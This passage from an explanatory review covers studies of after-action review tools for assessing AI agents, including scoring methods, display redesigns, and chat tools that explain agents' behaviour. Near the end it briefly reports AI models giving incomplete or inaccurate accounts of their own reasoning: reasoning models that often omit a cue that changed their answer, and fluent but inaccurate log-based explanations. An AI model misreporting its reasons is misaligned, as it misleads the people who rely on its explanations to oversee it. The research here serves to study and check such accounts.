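For the first prediction, 10 people named the exact square, compared with 3 for the second, 3 for the third and 80 for the fourth. The fourth move won the game, so it was easy to guess. For the second and third predictions, the grades suggest that people understood the agent better than the number of exact matches implies. On the second, 62% of participants chose the same square, which would have made three in a row. The agent made a different move but had this one among its top four, so they all earned an A. Most people did well on the third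 prediction too.

Participants may have earned high grades without learning much about this agent, because anyone who has played noughts and crosses would expect a competent player to make three in a row. Participants who saw no charts had the third-lowest average loss in value of the eight groups.

The new measures also revealed little difference between the groups. Right-or-wrong scoring had shown no significant differences. Loss in rank showed one, for the first prediction (*p* = 0.042), where people who saw the On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst charts were off by 15.4 ranks on average, compared with 10.6 for people with no charts and 6.8 for people with all three. It is hard to see why two charts would mislead people if adding a third fixes the problem. If the researchers tested all four predictions, they would get at least one result this strong by chance about 16% of the time. Rescoring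 the Four Towers predictions with both losses still showed no significant difference between explanations. Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

They also propose a score for a whole group, which compares the agent's ranking of the squares with the group's ranking by number of votes. They started from an existing measure, *rank-biased overlap*, which gives most weight to the top of each list, but it produced lower scores when group members agreed. In one group everybody predicted the fourth move correctly, so the group's list contained only one square and could not overlap much with the agent's list of 36. That group scored 0.57, while a group that split its votes between the agent's best and third-best squares scored 0.65. The researchers changed the formula to allow for short lists, which raised the scores to 1 and 0.955. The revised score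 still does not reflect the size of a majority, so a vote of 10 to 1 counts the same as one of 6 to 5.

### Scoring the review's opening question

These measures could help with step 3 of AAR/AI, where assessors say what should happen next. A Tug of War player can have hundreds of possible purchases, so even an assessor who understands the agent well will rarely predict its exact choice. With partial credit, researchers could see whether an assessor's predictions improve from one decision to the next. But the agent calculates search values for only its top 20 candidates, so researchers would have to extend the search to score any other purchase.

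Partial credit suits only one of the question's two meanings, because it uses the agent's own estimates to measure how well the assessor anticipated the agent. If the agent undervalues defence, an assessor who names the defensive purchase that is actually best will score poorly. Researchers who want to know whether people can recognise good play need an independent standard, such as the results of many games continued from the same position.

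Losses are also hard to compare between agents. If an agent gives every square nearly the same score, every wrong prediction has a small loss, whether or not people understand the agent.

Koujalgi and colleagues made prediction a separate task rather than a step of the review. They kept only two questions from AAR/AI, to avoid tiring participants. After each game, they asked what had happened, including anything good, bad or interesting, and whether the explanation helped show why the agent acted as it did.

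### A redesigned display

*Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) used loss in value to compare two versions of a display for the same board game. The developers had revised the original with GenderMag, a method for finding features that fail people who solve problems in certain ways. They worked through the display as an imaginary user, Abi, who avoids risk, lacks confidence with computers and likes to have complete information before acting. Of the 13 changes in the new version, participants often mentioned the exact percentages for every square and the list of the agent's top five moves.

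Of the 69 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, 34 saw the original display and 35 saw the new one. Everyone watched three games between two agents and assessed one of the agents. Before its moves, they predicted which square it would choose, gave a reason and rated their confidence. After the moves, they reported any flaw in its reasoning and suggested changes. After each game, they answered the same two AAR/AI questions as Koujalgi and colleagues' participants. Hamid and colleagues apply the name AAR/AI only to those two questions, but the sequence of predicting, watching, explaining and proposing changes is close to the inner loop. Both groups followed this sequence, so the study compares the displays and does not test the review.

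**Understanding.** The researchers gave points for correct statements about the agent and deducted points for certain misconceptions, using weights agreed with the agent's creator. Participants who used the new display averaged 129 points, and those who used the original averaged 109. The difference is barely significant in a one-tailed test for improvement (*p* = 0.049), and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The researchers also randomly assigned 17 whole sessions to the displays but analysed the results as if they had assigned each participant separately.

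The score probably also rewards people for writing more. Someone who made every correct statement once would earn only 52 points, so the averages above 100 must include points for repeated statements. People with the new display also referred to the explanations somewhat more often, so part of their higher score may come from longer or more repetitive answers.

The scoring included three kinds of remark about flaws: that the agent had misjudged a square, had not followed its own scores, or had chosen a bad move. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people made any of these remarks. The significant differences were in general descriptions of the agent. More people with the new display said, correctly, that it picks high-scoring squares and that it ignores the opponent's moves, and fewer called it random or illogical. Unlike the controlled experiment, this study had no list of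 known faults to check the remarks against, so it does not show how many of the reported flaws were real.

The new display did not improve predictions. The average loss in value was slightly worse with it (0.126) than without it (0.113), but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.089). The list of top moves may partly explain this result, because it showed the agent's ranking from its *previous* turn, before the opponent had replied. At one point in the first game, the agent played a square that was not on the old list. Of the 34 people with the original display, 20 predicted that move, compared with only 8 of the 35 with the new one. At another point, the list helped by steering people away from a tempting square that the agent did not choose. Hamid and colleagues picked out both cases after seeing the results, but people with the new display did choose moves from the list more often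 overall (*p* = 0.013).

Knowing that an agent picks high scores is therefore of limited use for prediction unless people also know how the scores will change. An assessor in Tug of War could make the same mistake by using one round's tree to predict the next, although the agent builds a new tree every round.

After the study, Hamid and colleagues discovered that the amount of noise in the agent had differed between the three games, so participants who thought they were learning about one agent had watched three slightly different ones. The researchers discarded the answers to a final question about the agent's method but kept the remarks from the individual games, which participants may have based partly on what they had learned from an earlier version. The agent's creator thought the differences had little effect on its play.

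The developers had designed the changes with Abi in mind, and women in the study were more likely than men to share Abi's style. Women's scores for understanding were significantly higher with the new display (127.5 against 99.1). Men's scores were also somewhat higher, but not significantly so. The researchers do not report testing whether the new display helped women more than men.

*Loss in Value*, a later workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, uses that measure to examine who benefits from an explanation and when.

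### From one agent to a team

Dodge moved to Pennsylvania State University in 2022 and continued to develop the review there. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes a project with the software company Kitware to extend AAR/AI and the earlier tree displays to other agents and to war games. The US Army, whose debriefings AAR/AI was adapted from, funded the project from February 2024 to February 2026.

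Kitware's *MIXTAPE* presents the resulting platform, open-source software for training and examining teams of agents in StarCraft II and other environments. Users can replay games side by side, see how an agent balances goals such as reaching a place and fighting enemies, and look for signs that agents are coordinating. Someone assessing a team has to work out which agent's decision caused a result and in which round the agent made it. Kitware lists after-action review tools among the platform's functions and plans controlled user studies, but reports no results from any.

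Kitware is also exploring whether language models could write after-action reviews from recordings of play. This would save time, but assessors would no longer have to predict and explain for themselves. They could passively accept the language model's account unless the tool required them to give their own first.

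## Review tools in which the agent answers questions

In AAR/AI, the facilitator asks the questions and the assessor answers them. In some other review tools, the person asks the questions after the event, and the agent, or software answering on its behalf, replies. The idea is older than AAR/AI, but language models have made such tools much easier to build.

### Full Spectrum Command

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California and Quicksilver Software developed for the US Army. The player plays a captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers fighting in a town. The player plans the mission, directs it from the ground and then goes through an after-action review with an instructor.

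The captain gives orders to platoons, and the software breaks each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building becomes two tasks, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. The software then divides the assault by floor and by room, and finally into movements for individual soldiers, who also take cover or return fire without being ordered to. A player may no longer see how the soldiers' behaviour relates to the order. Players might decide that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for a failure they caused.

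The game therefore logged a time-stamped record whenever a soldier fired, a unit formed or changed, or a task began or changed status. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. For the review, the software picked out nine kinds of event, including casualties, first contact with the enemy and the completion of a platoon's task, and marked them on a timeline. Clusters of marks often showed when something important had happened. However, a casualty shows when a mistake took effect, which may be long after the captain made it.

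During the replay, the player could click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon. The questions covered its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The software looked up the answer in the log and put it into a prepared sentence, such as "This mission consists of two steps: secure building perimeter and assault building."

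Because the menu was fixed, the software could answer every question on it, but the menu had no "why" questions. The soldiers followed stored procedures that gave the order of the steps but not the reasons for it, so the software could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter first. An earlier system, Debrief (1994), could give a limited kind of reason for agents' decisions in simulated air combat. It retrieved the agent's state at the time of a decision, changed parts of it and checked which changes led to a different decision.

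Early versions of Full Spectrum Command also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. This was reasonable for a game meant to teach captains, but someone assessing the agent would have found those answers the most useful.

When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results included nothing about the explanations, which van Lent and colleagues planned to study separately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, continues the work and describes plans to combine the question-answering tool with an automated tutor.

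### Whether AAR/AI came first

Full Spectrum Command had an explainable AI system in its after-action review by 2003, and Debrief was earlier still. Khanna and colleagues' claim that "AAR/AI is the first use of AAR in AI" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Dodge and colleagues do not mention Full Spectrum Command when they discuss previous work on after-action review.

It would be more accurate to say that AAR/AI was the first procedure to adapt the Army's steps so that a person could assess an AI agent. Neither of the older systems contradicts this narrower claim. Full Spectrum Command reviews the captain's decisions, and the soldiers' answers help the captain understand what happened to the orders, whereas AAR/AI reviews the agent's decisions. Khanna and colleagues probably had this difference in mind, because the paragraph before the claim in their paper mentions earlier reviews for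 teams of people and unmanned vehicles.

### Questioning a teammate in Minecraft

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent tool for questioning an agent. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft, a game in which players collect blocks and build with them. Marks on the ground show the floor plan, and the partners can share materials through a chest.

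The researchers provide two agents. One follows a decision tree, a set of branching rules written by people, and moves through five phases as the house nears completion. It can collect materials but cannot place blocks, so the person has to place them. The other agent uses a language model to turn typed instructions into actions, and it can place blocks.

Afterwards, the person opens what the researchers call the After-Action Explanation tool. It plays two videos in step, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the agent's, and has a timeline with markers at the agent's decision points. Beside the videos is a chat window connected to the language model GPT-4. With each question, GPT-4 receives:

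- a *context file*, written before the mission, which describes the task, the agents' abilities and how they make decisions;
- a *timeline file* of logged events, which can include the agents' positions, actions and beliefs;
- the conversation so far;
- the time currently showing on the video.

GPT-4 does not receive the video, so it has no basis for answering questions about anything on the screen that the log left out. The log is selective because the researchers recorded events rather than regular snapshots, to keep the file short enough to analyse easily.

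Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough for the whole house. The person notices this in the replay and asks which phase the agent was in. The answer helps the person work with the agent in the next game. The agent learns nothing from the exchange, although the paper's title refers to a "shared" mental model. Gu and colleagues suggest using the conversations to improve the agent in future work.

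The researchers report no test with users. They propose a study in which people would build three houses, with or without the tool between games. The researchers could introduce random errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether people work out why it misbehaved. This would be a good test because the researchers would know the true cause. But the study as described would compare the whole tool with no tool, so it could not show whether the chat adds anything to the videos and the timeline.

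### Tools for several agents

MIXTAPE, the platform Kitware developed with Penn State for teams of agents, relies mostly on charts and diagrams rather than a chat. It can draw an agent's learned behaviour as states and the conditions for moving between them, which Kitware found particularly useful for understanding failures. It also compares activity inside the agents' neural networks to find moments when the agents seem to coordinate.

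In early experiments, Kitware uses a language model to describe the game automatically from footage, whereas the Minecraft tool relies on logs. Footage may capture events that a log omits, but it shows only what the agents did. A model given only footage has to guess at their reasons, as a human spectator would.

### Who makes the first guess

AAR/AI and the Minecraft tool differ most in who proposes the first explanation. An AAR/AI assessor predicts the agent's action, watches it and suggests a cause before seeing the agent's reasoning. In the Minecraft tool, the person can ask the agent for the cause as soon as something looks odd.

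In the wood example, a person might guess that the agent doesn't know how much wood they have. This would be wrong, because the game sends the agent a list of everything the person is carrying. The fault would more likely be in the rules, which might tell the agent to chop wood in that phase however much the person has. Writing down the guess before asking GPT-4 could help the person discover and correct their misconception. If they only asked GPT-4, they might accept its answer without noticing the misconception, which could then mislead them in the next game.

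In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues argue more generally for this approach. They came to see using an explanation as a kind of learning, and they doubt that people will get much from ready-made explanations.

The Oregon State group never isolated the effect of predicting first, but research on *cognitive forcing*, which includes making people commit to a judgement before they see an AI system's recommendation, provides some evidence. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (*n* = 373), particularly among people less inclined to think hard. In another study, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they got no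 explanation, and less likely still when they saw the complete solution. These experiments tested whether people accept advice, not whether they understand why an agent acted, so they are only indirect evidence about AAR/AI.

There are also good reasons to let people ask first. The students in the first AAR/AI study had to answer the same questions at eight stops, and some found this repetitive. A chat lets people go straight to what puzzles them and ask follow-up questions. A chat with access to the agent's estimates could also have helped the student who wanted to know why the agent had not spent all its minerals. A first guess can also do harm if a novice becomes attached to it. Several students in the first study were certain that the agent had long-term plans it could not have had.

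A person can ask for a fact, such as "Which phase was the agent in?", and work out the cause from the answer, or ask for the cause directly, as in "Why did it keep chopping?" Full Spectrum Command answered only questions of fact, so the captain and the instructor still had to work out the causes themselves. Its designers regarded this as a limitation.

The ASQ-IT study combined the two designs by having people write down their hypotheses before querying the tool. But nobody appears to have directly compared guessing first with asking first. Researchers could do so by giving all participants the same replay and chat, but locking the chat for half the participants until they had written down a cause.

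### When a fluent answer is wrong

GPT-4 did not control the Minecraft agent, so any cause it gives for the agent's behavior is inferred from the files. For the decision-tree agent, the log includes the current phase, the active branches and the rule selected. If GPT-4 replied that the agent was saving wood for the roof, someone could check this against the rule that applied. The log for the agent that runs on a language model includes the conversation and the commands it chose, but not what led the model to choose them.

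Research on robots suggests that people's satisfaction with an answer is a poor measure of whether it is true. Gu and colleagues cite a user study in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its log files. The explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. In another study they cite, users preferred a language model's explanations to rule-based ones.

Some tools build a simpler imitation of the agent and explain the imitation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used decision trees to imitate two agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The trees' accuracy ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on the agent and the behaviour. At 83%, even a perfect description of the tree would be wrong about the agent's choice about one time in six. Participants read an explanation and then predicted the agent's next move "according to the explanation",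 which reverses the order used in AAR/AI. Their predictions show whether they understood the explanation, which could itself be wrong about the agent.

If the agent is a language model, a person could question it directly, but its account may also leave out the real cause. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as misleading examples, and examined cases where a cue had changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers, described the cue's influence in 59% of those cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The tests were artificial, used early models, and examined reasoning written before an answer rather than replies to questions afterwards.

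*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a way to make such accounts easier to check. Its software turns the record of an agent's actions into a structured, step-by-step report, then writes a short narrative from that report. A reader who doubts a sentence in the narrative can look for the matching step in the report. This check should expose invented events, as well as actions that conflict with what the agent knew. It can't establish the cause of an action if the original record doesn't contain that cause.

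### Uptake by other groups

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the AAR/AI experiment. The 2023 study that used the AAR/AI steps to assess ChatGPT's faults in software engineering teaching is still the clearest adaptation by outsiders. MIXTAPE extends the approach to new settings but is not independent, because Dodge's university is a partner.

Other researchers have started from the Army's review rather than from AAR/AI. Gu and colleagues cite the Oregon State group's Four Towers experiment but none of the group's papers on AAR/AI. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* does not cite AAR/AI either, although it tests reviews of work that people and machines did together.

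In that study, 66 people each supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles, taking control at obstacles and correcting the vehicles' mistakes when they flagged the wrong objects. Participants then reviewed four moments from their drive and completed a second drive. One group watched a replay with colours showing hazards and the vehicles' status, another watched a plain screen recording, and the third had only a spoken description. In all three groups, the experimenter told participants what they should have done, so neither the participants nor the system had to offer the first explanation.

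Scores for task performance and for awareness of what the vehicles were doing rose between the drives, but the three kinds of review did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.37 and 0.64). Awareness improved by an average of 19% with the coloured replay, 10% with the recording and 20% with speech alone. The coloured replay gave the greatest improvement in awareness only among people who had scored below average on the first drive, and that difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.10). The paper's abstract nevertheless credits the coloured replay with the greatest improvement.

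The researchers acknowledge that their study had no comparison group without a review, so practice alone might explain the better scores on the second drive. The controlled experiment by Khanna and colleagues still seems to be the only one to compare people who used AAR/AI with people who did not.
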